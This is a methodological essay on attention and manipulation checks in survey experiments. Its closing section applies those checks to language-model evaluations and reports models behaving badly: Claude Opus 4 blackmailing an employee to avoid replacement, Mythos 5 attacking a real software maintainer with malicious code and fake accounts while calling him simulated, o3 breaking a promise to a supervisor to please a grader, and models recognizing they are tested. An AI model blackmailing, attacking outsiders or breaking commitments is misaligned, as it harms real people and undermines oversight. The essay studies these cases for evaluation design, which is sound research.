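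Matsuura and colleagues recruited 600 people, half on Mechanical Turk and half on Prolific, and showed them screenshots of seven phishing emails and seven genuine ones. They classed 41% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 4% on Prolific as dishonest for finishing in under three minutes or giving a nonsensical answer to an open question. Of the rest, everyone included in the analysis passed a plain attention check, but 34 people on Mechanical Turk and 122 on Prolific failed an instructional manipulation check (IMC).

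On Mechanical Turk, people who failed the instructional manipulation check (IMC) differed significantly from those who passed in how accurately they recognized both genuine and phishing emails. On Prolific, the two groups differed significantly only on genuine emails (p = 0.26 for phishing emails). The study shows that screening with an IMC can change results, but gives mixed evidence that it removes likely phishing victims. The Mechanical Turk comparison includes only 34 people who failed, and they differed from those who passed in other ways. For example, 59% had a college degree, compared with 78% of those who passed.

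People who are careless in a survey may not be careless with email. Someone rushing through a paid questionnaire might read a message from their bank closely because their own money is at stake. Participants also knew that some of the emails were fake, which would make most people more careful than usual.

Even so, the study gives a good reason to distinguish between kinds of carelessness. Many of the dishonest participants on Mechanical Turk called every email phishing. They scored very well on the phishing emails and badly on the genuine ones, so their answers didn't show whether they could spot a fake. Matsuura and colleagues considered many of these answers noise that researchers should exclude. A person who looked at each email but missed a hidden instruction earlier in the survey is a different case, because they may read their own inbox the same way.

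The researcher with the article about a draft faces the same choice. Participants who skip the article tell her very little about how expecting a draft changes people's views, but they belong in her sample if she wants to know what would happen if a newspaper printed it, because many of the newspaper's readers would skip it too.

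## Ways to use checks while keeping the random groups comparable

A researcher can study how the article about a draft affects the people who read it without dropping anyone after the treatment. She can write materials that more people will read, measure attention before assigning the articles, or keep everyone and use an analysis that allows for inattention. Changing the design is usually better, because most of the analyses depend on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

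### Testing the materials on other people first

In a pilot study, the researcher tries out her articles and checks on people who won't take part in the main experiment. If many of them get the factual question wrong, she can ask them why and rewrite the article or the question. A pilot of the nuclear weapons experiment, for example, might have shown that careful readers could fail its check. Aronow and colleagues recommend pilots to make treatments and checks clearer, but warn that pilot participants may not resemble the people in the main experiment.

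A pilot can be small if the treatment changes the construct much more than the outcome. Suppose the article raises the expectation of a draft by 20 points and lowers support for the war by 6, and both ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researcher needs about 25 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change in expectation, but about 270 to detect the change in support.

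She can also use the pilot to set a minimum time on the page. Harden, Sokhey and Runge (2018), in *Accounting for Noncompliance in Survey Experiments*, suggest starting from research on reading speed. Adults normally read about 250 words per minute, and speed readers can read up to 700. A 300-word article would take most people about 72 seconds and the fastest readers about 26, so someone who leaves the page after 10 seconds can't have read it all.

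If many pilot participants leave too soon, the article may be too long. Rettig and Blom (2024) studied how the length of a treatment text affects whether members of an online panel read it. They advise researchers to shorten their questions so that people of different backgrounds and abilities will read them, because removing inattentive people is likely to leave a biased sample.

### Screening people or making them try again

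A researcher can also give everyone an attention check at the start and randomly assign only those who pass. The groups stay comparable, but the result describes only people who pass the check. With the invented check from earlier, 690 of 1,000 people pass, and the expected effect of the article grows from −7.0 points to −9.1. If she has to pay all 1,000 people, the effect grows by only about 8% relative to its standard error, because the sample is smaller. If the people who fail leave after one question and cost her almost nothing, she can keep recruiting until 1,000 have passed, which raises that gain to 30%.

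Making people repeat a check until they pass keeps everyone in the sample. Oppenheimer and colleagues did this in their second study, with 144 people at New York University. They moved the IMC to the beginning, and anyone who failed had to retake it before continuing. Fifty people (35%) failed at first; 35 of them passed on the second attempt, nine on the third, five on the fourth and one on the fifth. Everyone then said how much they would pay for a soda on the beach.

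| | Resort | Grocery store | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the IMC at once | $2.96 | $2.02 | $0.94 |
| Passed after trying again | $3.23 | $2.13 | $1.10 |

Both differences were statistically significant. In the first study, where nobody had to retry, people who failed offered $0.62 less for the soda from the resort. Oppenheimer and colleagues concluded that these people had been careless rather than indifferent to where the soda came from.

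The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers compared two separate studies instead of randomly assigning who had to retry. The first estimate was also very imprecise. The improvement from −$0.62 to $1.10 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$0.50 to $3.90, so it could be due to chance. The spread of prices named by people who had failed changed more clearly, with the standard deviation falling from $5.10 to about $1.10. But the reported statistics imply that six to eight of the 144 people are missing from the price comparison. If they had named absurdly high prices, leaving them out would also have reduced the spread.

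Retrying is still a sensible precaution for questionnaires, since it comes before the treatment and loses no participants. In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, people who got an attention check wrong received feedback and another attempt. The researchers excluded only the few who needed four attempts at one check or seven in total. But a retried IMC is a poor choice before a reasoning problem, because it can make people more careful than usual.

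Just warning people seems to do less. *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* compared two kinds of warning with no warning in a survey of 812 people. With an "active" warning, 63% of participants missed none of six attention checks, compared with 55% with no warning and 52% with a "passive" one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect of the active warning was a 10% fall in the number of missed checks, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to a 25% rise.

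### Mock vignettes

A check about sports or favorite colors may not show how closely someone will read an article. John Kane, Yamil Velez and Jason Barabas designed the mock vignette, which they describe in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (2023), to resemble the experiment more closely. It works like this:

1. Everyone reads the same passage of about 140 words on a neutral topic.
2. On new screens, with no way back to the passage, everyone answers up to three factual questions about it.
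3. The researcher randomly assigns participants to treatments.
4. Participants read the treatment, answer the outcome question and then answer a factual question about the treatment.
5. The researcher reports the intention-to-treat effect, followed by the effect at each level of performance on the mock vignette.

One of the passages is about a rumored policy that would make all federally funded research free to the public immediately. The questions ask what the passage was about, what it reported about the rumor, and how long publishers can currently withhold such research. In a sample from Mechanical Turk, 80%, 44% and 73% of participants answered these correctly. Each question has six options, so someone guessing would get all three right about once in 200 attempts.

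Kane, Velez and Barabas tested the method by repeating published experiments, and their supplement, *Analyze the Attentive & Bypass Bias*, gives detailed results. In one experiment, some people read that economists expected student loan forgiveness to harm the economy. This lowered support for forgiveness by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale among people who had answered the mock vignette question correctly, and by 0.41 among those who hadn't. In another, people read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally, presented as a matter of either free speech or public safety. The safety version lowered support for allowing the rally by 0.51 points among people who had passed and 0.36 among those who had failed. Even with 1,040 participants, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.31).

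The largest test compared mock vignettes with IMCs. About 9,000 people answered three questions of each kind, in random order, and then took part in two of four experiments. These are the estimated average effects, in standard deviations:

| | Mock vignette questions | IMCs |
|---|---|---|
| None correct | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| All three correct | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Both kinds of question identified people who responded more strongly to the treatments. The mock vignettes did so slightly better in the combined data, but most of their advantage came from one experiment about welfare. They were also better at predicting whether someone would correctly answer a factual question about the treatment. People who got all three mock vignette questions right were 36 percentage points more likely to answer it correctly than people who got none right, compared with 28 points for the IMCs.

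The IMCs did much better here than in the comparison by Lundmark and colleagues, where people who missed a hidden instruction responded as strongly as people who followed it. This may be partly because using three IMCs instead of one reduces the influence of luck. The experiments also differed.

A larger effect among high scorers does not prove that attention caused the difference, because nobody randomly assigned attention. High scorers' age or education might explain it instead. Older people tended to score higher on the mock vignettes, and Black and Hispanic participants tended to score lower. When Kane, Velez and Barabas allowed the treatment effects to vary with the traits that predicted scores, most of their results barely changed. In the Klan experiment, the gap between those who passed and those who failed shrank from 0.15 points to 0.10.

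A mock vignette would be most useful to the researcher with the article about a draft if she found no effect on support. If people who scored high on the mock vignette showed no effect either, inattention would be a less likely explanation. She should choose a vignette about something other than war or the military, because a related passage could affect everyone's views before the experiment began. She would still need a factual question about the article itself, since people who read the vignette closely may skim the article.

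### Asking before or after the treatment

Many researchers want to know whether a treatment's effect varies with traits such as attention. Asking about a trait before the treatment may change how people respond, while the treatment may change their answers if they are asked afterwards. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, work out how much each problem can bias the results.

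Suppose the researcher first asks people whether they have a son of draft age. The article then lowers support for the war by 20 percentage points among those who do and by 4 points among those who don't. The difference is 16 points, but the question may have made parents think about their sons while reading. Let θ be the largest share of people in any group who could have answered differently about the war because of the question. If the question could push answers in only one direction, the difference she would have found without asking it is within 2θ of her estimate. That difference is between 6 and 26 points if θ is 5%, and it could be zero if θ is 8%.

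In this case the researcher can ask at the end whether participants have a son, because reading an article can't change the answer. But she can't leave a question about trust in the government until the end, because the article might affect that trust.

Blackwell and colleagues apply their method to Horowitz and Klaus's experiment in Kenya's Rift Valley. Participants heard a campaign speech that did or did not mention land disputes, then rated how likely they were to support the candidate. Horowitz and Klaus expected the land speech to work better on people who felt insecure about their land rights. They asked about land rights before the speech for a random half of participants and after it for the rest. In both halves, the land speech seemed to work better on insecure people, by 25 to 50 percentage points.

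When the question came after the speech, the true difference could be zero if asking then had changed just 7% of people's answers about their land rights. Blackwell and colleagues considered 12% plausible, which would put the difference anywhere from −102 to +114 points. When the question came first, it would have had to change about 20% of people's support for the candidate for the true difference to be zero, but this calculation also assumes that the question could push support in only one direction. Each half of the sample had fewer than 200 people, so the confidence intervals included zero even with no bias.

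The average effect of the speech on reported land insecurity was about 2 percentage points and not statistically significant. This small average doesn't rule out larger effects on individuals, because the speech could have made some people feel less secure and others more secure.

Blackwell and colleagues recommend measuring the trait in a survey some weeks earlier where possible, or taking it from existing records. They also cite two studies that found little harm in asking just before the treatment. In one, Sheagley and Clifford got similar results whether they measured traits then or in an earlier survey. There is also evidence that mock vignettes hardly change treatment effects, so asking before the treatment is the better default for attention. Asking about the subject of the experiment at that point is riskier. A researcher who can't ask weeks earlier can randomize whether the question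 comes before or after the treatment, much as in the four-group design.

### Reporting everyone's results beside the pass rates

The researcher should always report the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to each group, and the share of each group that passed the check. Random assignment justifies the intention-to-treat comparison without any assumption about who was paying attention, as long as everyone answers the outcome question and nobody's article affects another person's answers.

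The pass rates help readers interpret the effect. If the article lowers support by 6 points and 60% of people pass, the effect on people who read it attentively may be larger. If 98% pass, that effect is probably about 6 points. A difference in pass rates between the groups also suggests that the treatment affected who passed.

Harden and colleagues think the intention-to-treat effect is usually the wrong thing to estimate in a survey experiment. Most researchers want to know how people respond to the information in a text, not what happens when the text merely appears on a screen. A doctor, by contrast, may want to know what happens when a drug becomes available, including to patients who don't take it. Harden and colleagues reviewed 130 political science articles with survey experiments and found that only about 12% reported a measure such as the time people spent on the treatment text.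 Manipulation checks, another way to measure attention, appeared in 29 articles, but researchers commonly reported only a summary of the answers.

The effect on participants who read the material is often the more interesting quantity. But estimating it takes stronger assumptions, so it should appear alongside the intention-to-treat effect.

### Bounds on the effect among always-passers

Dropping people who fail a check can mislead because the treatment may affect who passes. Researchers can still calculate the largest and smallest effects their data allow among always-passers, the people who would pass whichever group they were assigned to. Aronow and colleagues describe a way to do this, called trimming bounds, which builds on earlier work by Zhang and Rubin and by Lee.

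Suppose 1,000 people read each article and then say whether the war should end. In each group, 100 people fail the check. Among those who pass, 60% say yes after the draft article and 50% say yes after the other one.

Some of the 900 people who pass after the draft article might have failed after the other article. Only 100 people failed after the other article, and random assignment made the groups alike, so this is true of at most about 100 of the 900. The remaining people, at least about 800, are always-passers. The researcher doesn't know which 800 they are, so she considers two extremes, one in which the other 100 all said no and one in which they all said yes. She does the same for the other article.

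| | Draft article | Other article |
|---|---|---|
| People who pass | 900 | 900 |
| People who pass and say yes | 540 | 450 |
| Highest possible share of always-passers who say yes | 540 / 800 = 67.5% | 450 / 800 = 56.25% |
| Lowest possible share of always-passers who say yes | 440 / 800 = 55% | 350 / 800 = 43.75% |

The smallest possible effect is 55 − 56.25, or about −1 percentage point, and the largest is 67.5 − 43.75, or about +24 points. Simply comparing the people who pass gives an effect of 10 points, but she can't rule out a slightly negative effect even though only 10% fail.

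The range grows quickly as more people fail. If 300 people fail in each group, she can be certain only that at least 400 of the 700 who pass are always-passers. The share of always-passers who say yes could be anywhere from 30% to 100% after the draft article and from 12.5% to 87.5% after the other one. The effect therefore lies between about −58 and +88 points, so she learns almost nothing about it. Sampling error would widen both ranges further.

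Having more treatments makes the problem worse. For each group, the share of passers to trim is

sum of the failure rates in all the other groups ÷ pass rate in this group.

With a 10% failure rate, this is 11% for two groups and 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9) for five. In the repeat of the nuclear weapons experiment, the bounds for all the groups overlapped, and Aronow and colleagues called these bounds largely uninformative.

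The range shrinks if the researcher assumes the treatment can change check results in only one direction. If the draft article never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have passed, equal pass rates mean it changed nobody's result. Everyone who passes is then an always-passer, and the effect is 10 points. If the pass rates differ, she needs to trim only the group with the higher rate.

*Bounding Causal Effects in Survey Experiments with Noncompliance or Inattention* (Tyler, 2025) gives a real case where this assumption matters. Dancygier and Wiedemann had some people read about companies that buy homes as investments and others read that broccoli is healthy. The first text raised support for expropriating corporate landlords from 60% to 69% and lowered the pass rate on a factual question from 78% to 74%. If people who passed had the same levels of support as everyone else, the effect among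 always-passers would lie between −34 and +58 points without the assumption and between about 6 and 11 points with it.

So the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the text about landlords made anyone pass the check who would have failed it after reading about broccoli. That seems quite likely, since some people find housing more interesting than vegetables, but the pass rates can't show whether it happened.

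Tyler's method also allows for lucky guesses and gives bounds for people who would be attentive to either text. The factual question had four options, so inattentive people could pass 25% of the time by guessing. If they did, about 12% of those who passed after reading about landlords would have been guessing. The method assumes that attentive people always pass, but badly written questions often make them fail.

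### Dividing by the share who took up the treatment

Instrumental variables analysis gives a single figure instead of a range. Here the researcher uses it to estimate the effect on people who took up the treatment, meaning that they read the article because she assigned it to them. She divides the intention-to-treat effect by their share of the group. If the article lowers average support by 6 points and 60% of people read it, the estimate is

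−6 ÷ 0.6 = −10 points.

This works because the effect on everyone is an average of the effects on readers and non-readers:

−6 = 0.6 × (effect on readers) + 0.4 × (effect on non-readers).

If the effect on non-readers is zero, the effect on readers must be −10. Statisticians call the assumption of zero effect on non-readers the exclusion restriction.

The assumption fails if people can fail the check and still respond to the treatment. Someone might read only the headline, see that a draft is likely and become less supportive of the war. Suppose this lowers support by 3 points among the 40% who don't read the article. The effect on readers is then −8, because 0.6 × (−8) + 0.4 × (−3) = −6, but the researcher's estimate is still −10. When the share who take up the treatment is p, the error is

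(1 − p) ÷ p × (effect on people who did not take it up).

Aronow and colleagues advise caution because neither the design nor the data can guarantee that the treatment has zero effect on people who fail. In the experiments that Lundmark and colleagues analyzed, people who failed a check responded to the treatment in about a third of the runs, which suggests that the effect often isn't zero.

With this method, the researcher needs to know only how many people read the article, not which ones. If readers pass her check 90% of the time and non-readers 20% of the time, 62% of people will pass, and dividing by 0.62 gives −9.7. This is close to the right answer because the readers who fail roughly offset the non-readers who pass. They would not if the check were so difficult that many readers failed.

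Take-up is hard to define, and different choices can produce very different estimates. Kane, Velez and Barabas calculated the estimate for their own experiments in many ways, using either a factual question or different minimum reading times, and treating each group in turn as the one that received the treatment. In the student loan experiment, the results ranged from 0.46 to 10.99 standard deviations, according to their supplement. Absurdly large estimates like 10.99 arise when a strict minimum reading time counts very few people as readers, because the researcher then divides by a tiny number. Harden and colleagues, who favor the method, advise researchers to choose their definition with a pilot and write it down before they collect the data.

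Dividing by 0.6 increases the standard error by the same factor as the effect. A standard error of 3.5 points for the effect of −6 becomes about 5.8 points for the estimate of −10. Correcting the effect size this way therefore makes the effect no easier to distinguish from zero, because it does not recover the statistical power lost to inattention.

*Improving precision through design and analysis in experiments with noncompliance* discusses methods that can be more precise than instrumental variables. They rely on "principal ignorability", which is roughly the assumption that the researcher has measured all the traits in which people who would take up the treatment differ from people who wouldn't. In a reanalysis of an experiment on getting people to vote, these methods produced confidence intervals about half as wide as those from instrumental variables, but the narrower intervals are useful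 only if the researcher has measured the right traits.

### Adjusting for traits that affect both attention and the outcome

*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* (2025) makes a similar assumption to improve on simple exclusion. The aim is to estimate the effect the treatment would have if everyone were also made to pay attention. The researcher still drops people who fail the check, but controls for traits that affect both attention and the outcome.

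Suppose again that the article about a draft has no effect on support for the war, and that interest in politics affects both support and who passes:

| Interest in politics | Share of participants | Average support after either article | Pass after the draft article | Pass after the other article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| Low | 50% | 40 | 70% | 50% |

After exclusion, the draft group averages 51.3 and the other group 52.9, a false effect of −1.6 points. The difference arises because the draft article kept more low-interest people in the sample, and they support the war less.

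If the researcher measured interest before the experiment, she can compare the random groups separately among people with high interest and among people with low interest. Both comparisons correctly show no effect. To estimate the effect on everyone, she averages the two results using the shares in the full sample, 50% each. Using the shares among people who pass would give too much weight to those with high interest.

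This works only if people who fail would have answered like people who pass and have the same level of interest, had they paid attention. Reading ability, for example, might break this assumption if it affects both who passes and what people think of the war. She could also control for education, but education is only a rough measure of reading ability. The assumption is still weaker than the one behind simple exclusion, which requires that no trait affects both attention and the outcome.

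The paper applies the method to two published experiments. One tested whether a documentary could reduce how much meat and other animal products people eat, and the other tested whether seeing a flag makes people more politically conservative. In the documentary experiment, concern for animals could matter because people who care about animals may watch more closely and also eat less meat. Age could matter in the flag experiment, since older people tend to be more attentive and more conservative.

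Controlling for traits does not help if the outcome affects attention. The researcher also should not control for anything the treatment could have changed, such as how interested people say they are after reading the article. She has to decide which traits might matter, and measure them, before the experiment begins.

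## Checks of understanding and belief in language model studies

Researchers usually study a language model's behavior by running it many times on a scenario and counting how often it does something wrong, such as lying or attacking a computer system. Each run takes the place of a participant. Runs of one model on the same scenario differ only because its output is partly random, so researchers who give two versions of the scenario to fresh runs don't need random assignment to make the groups alike.

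Researchers need to know how the model understood the scenario. A run may end well because the model misread its options or recognized that it was being tested. To check for this, researchers have adapted most of the checks used on people. As in human experiments, dropping the runs that fail these checks can give misleading results, because the scenario may affect which runs pass.

### Questions about the rules and the task

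In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Almost any series of choices could make sense, so a model's choices alone don't show whether it understands the game. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana and colleagues (2024) therefore asked the model about the rules (the lowest amount a player can earn in one round), the history (what a player did in round 5) and the running totals. They drew the questions from three 100-round games against an opponent that played at random.

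This check works like the comprehension quiz in the public goods game and has a similar weakness. A model can look up round 5 or find the lowest payoff without working out that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. But Fontana and colleagues used the answers to improve the prompt, as an experimenter would use a pilot study, so they didn't select games based on answers given after treatment.

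Emura and Sugawara (2026) dropped data in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, which tested whether models, like busy people, rely on what is plausible when they have two things to do at once. A distracted reader may take "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. In the dual task, the words of each sentence alternated with the parts of a sum, and the model had to solve the sum and then answer a question about the sentence. In the comparison conditions, the model either saw no sums or ignored them.

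They first chose models that could do both tasks reasonably well, which ruled out GPT-3.5-turbo. Then they removed sentence types on which a model scored below 80% when it had no sums to do. Finally, they removed the trials in which the model got the sum wrong.

Screening the sentence types resembles an attention check before the treatment, since having to solve sums can't affect answers given without them. But those answers also seem to serve as the comparison condition, so a sentence type that scores above 80% by luck would make the later drop in accuracy look too large. With 160 sentences of each type and plausibility, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 3 points, so this matters only for types close to the cutoff. The screening also removed different sentence types for different models, which is a bigger problem. It removed two of the eight types for every model, plus one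 more for DeepSeek-V3 and three more for Gemma-3.

Removing trials with a wrong sum is sensible in that a model that skips the sum isn't doing two tasks. The sum works like a factual manipulation check, showing whether the treatment took effect. But the removal also selects on a post-treatment answer, which can bias the result. Suppose the model concentrates on the sums in half of the trials, getting 95% of the sums and 80% of the sentences right. In the other half it concentrates on the sentences, getting 50% of the sums and 100% of the sentences right. Its accuracy on sentences is 90% overall but only 87% in the trials with a correct sum, so the exclusion makes the second task look more harmful than it was. If hard sums and hard sentences tended to occur together, the exclusion would instead make the second task look less harmful than it was.

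Emura and Sugawara applied the same criteria to 33 people and kept 14. The human results therefore come from people who are unusually good at doing sums while reading, and the sample was too small for statistical tests.

### Beliefs instilled by training

In studies of language models, a belief usually means a claim that the model repeats and acts on as if it were true. Researchers can try to change a belief by training the model further, a treatment that isn't available in experiments on people.

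*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied a side effect of reinforcement learning. In this training, an automated grader scores a model's output, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. A model might learn to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers want. These aims are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made models believe that the grader's scoring conflicted with the developers' wishes.

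The researchers trained two copies of OpenAI's o3 model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, because a model might disbelieve a grader's preference stated in the prompt or recognize a test. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, for versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run without safety training.

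| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Here the documents are the treatment and the belief about the grader is the construct. Among other checks, Højmark and colleagues asked the trained models about the belief directly in early experiments, as in a manipulation check, and the models reliably gave the answers in the documents. But the belief often did not come up when the same models were working on a task. Even after the researchers changed the training to make the belief more prominent, models seldom recalled it in some settings. Similarly, a participant who can repeat that an article predicted a draft may not be thinking about the draft when rating the war.

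They also searched the runs for signs that a model suspected someone had planted the belief, and found no clear case. This search is a suspicion probe that doesn't ask the model anything, so it can't suggest the idea to the model, but it misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

A third check tested the whole method on models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, so each model's preference was already known. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right preference each time. It did worse with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. This model had learned its preference least well, so the fault may lie in the model rather than the method.

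Preliminary tests had also revealed an unwanted effect on a rival belief. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents in which European law requires a certain coding style, and it inferred that the leadership must also want that style. To prevent this, every set of documents presents two authorities in conflict, which serves the same purpose as a diagnostic check in experiments on people.

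Højmark and colleagues did not limit the comparison in the table to runs in which the model recalled the documents, so it estimates something like an intention-to-treat effect. In related experiments on coding style, however, they discarded garbled output and runs without a valid solution, including refusals. This selects runs by a post-treatment result, which could bias the comparison if one set of documents led to more refusals than the other.

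Keeping every run creates a different problem, because runs that don't recall the belief dilute its effect, as careless readers do in human experiments. If the effect were 80 points among runs that recall the belief, the measured difference would be 16 points if 20% recalled it and 78 points if nearly all did. Better recall could then explain the whole increase between the early and late versions. Højmark and colleagues considered this and other explanations and concluded that none was adequate. In their experiments on coding style, the late version followed the grader more than the early one did, but conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed its behavior about as much as before. Better recall should have increased those differences too, if the model already favored one of those authorities.

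Even a correct answer to a direct question may not show that a model has learned the fact. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for replacing a single fact stored in a model. With the most successful method, a small Llama model gave the new answer 78% of the time when it answered freely, up from 18% before the edit. But when the edited models were shown the old and new answers side by side and asked to choose from memory, they picked the new one much less often.

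The two questions are manipulation checks for the same change, but they give different results. Multiple choice isn't necessarily the better check, since showing the model the old answer may make it revert to that answer. These editing methods also differ from training on thousands of documents, which may produce more stable beliefs. Still, the result gives researchers a reason to test an instilled belief in more than one format before they interpret a lack of effect on behavior.

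### Statements that a scenario is not real

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers check this reasoning for signs that the model doubts the scenario. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment in which models played an email assistant that could avoid replacement by blackmailing an employee. In one experiment, Anthropic instructed its model Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test.

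This suspicion probe came before the model chose whether to blackmail, so the question itself may have changed how often it did. The comparison is also correlational, like the one between Milgram's believers and doubters, because the model's stated belief was measured after treatment and not randomly assigned. When the model noticed the artificial details, it may also have thought harder about the ethics. If it always thought the situation was real, it might therefore blackmail someone more or less often than 55.1% of the time.

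An incident in July 2026 shows the opposite pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. At the same time, it stated that the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

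So the idea that a situation isn't real accompanied good behavior in one study and terrible behavior in the other, probably because it covers two beliefs. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks someone is testing its conduct, but less reason to hold back if it thinks its targets are simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the two beliefs separately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, UK AISI's report on the incident, and warned that they can bias results in opposite directions. Dropping every run in which the model remarks that the situation is fake would treat the two beliefs as one.

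Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often eight models would attack outsiders. In 60% of runs, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned such a test. As with people, the question may have revealed an unstated suspicion or created one.

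Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often but also recognized the test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

A model's statement that its targets are simulated may also be a result of its decision to attack rather than the cause. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its most common bad argument, present in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file. All 15 kinds of invalid argument they listed favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. The one-sided list is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and people checking arguments are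 more likely to notice bad ones for a false conclusion.

If the suspicion is right, dropping the runs in which the model calls the target simulated would remove many of the attacks a researcher most needs to count. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that such statements also occur in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real.

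Sometimes the researchers cause the mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A model that believed the instructions would have passed a check on whether it accepted the scenario, even though its belief was false.

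Researchers can also test in advance how realistic their materials are, as in a pilot study. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that models could not reliably tell the study's simulated transcripts from records of real use. Such a test doesn't depend on what a model writes in the scored run, so researchers don't have to drop runs because of it.

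### Questioning a copy of a run

Partway through a study, a researcher can save everything a language model has read and written so far, let one run continue from that point, and start another from the same text with a question added. Only the first run is scored, so the question can't influence the result, which removes the problem of reactivity. An experimenter can't duplicate a human participant in this way. The researcher can also put many different questions to separate copies of the model's run, or repeat one question to learn how often the model gives each answer.

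Järviniemi and colleagues used this method to replay the July incident. In long tasks, software regularly condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, which the model then works from. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then inserted up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Some copies of the model resumed the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Others answered questions about the situation.

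With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when given all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared for a further one in all 25 resumed runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate has a lower bound of about 86%.

Inattention to the summary is an unlikely explanation. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section with an explicit order not to attack, only 3 of 25 runs continued. The order served as an attention check that they could score from behavior, and the result shows that the summary usually affected the model's decisions.

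Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the edited summary still listed continuing the attack among the next steps. A resumed run therefore had a plan to carry out, while a questioned copy was only asked about harm. This makes the contradiction easier to understand but no less worrying, since models doing long tasks often work from such plans.

The size of the contradiction also depends on the question asked, as the amount of confusion did in the public goods game. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack when they answered that it would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch. When models could investigate the maintainer for several turns before answering, Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated.

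The timing of a check also affects the answer. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the 25 runs with all the clarifications and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The further the attack had gone, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't explain this, because another model, which judged what each run had discovered, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and evidence for one in only one run. Mythos 5 gave answers that fitted its actions, like people who infer their feelings from what they have just done.

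So asking the question in a copy of the run keeps it from affecting the outcome, but the model's answer can still depend on what happened in the run. Even if the copy is made before the model acts, the answer is post-treatment if the model has already read the part of the scenario that the researcher is varying. In the replays, the clarifications were the treatment, and they changed how often Mythos 5 gave the right answer. Keeping only the runs with a right answer would have kept few runs with no clarifications and most of those with 16. Järviniemi and colleagues instead reported the answers and the behavior side by side and dropped no runs for a wrong answer.

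A correct answer also doesn't show what guided the scored run. In the replays, 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, mentioned harm to real people or systems in their written reasoning. A question about harm may introduce a consideration that was absent from the scored run, so the answer shows only what the model can conclude when asked.

Asking a model to explain its own earlier thoughts is riskier still. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined experiments that seemed to show that models can report their internal states. In one, models had predicted labels calculated from their own internal activity, but simple classifiers given only the input text did at least as well. In another, models had to notice when researchers had altered their internal activity, but four models often reported an alteration when only the prompt had steered them toward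 a topic. A copy that explains why the model attacked during the run might similarly be constructing a plausible story from the transcript. Asking whether an attack would harm a real person avoids this difficulty, because the question is about the situation and not about the model.

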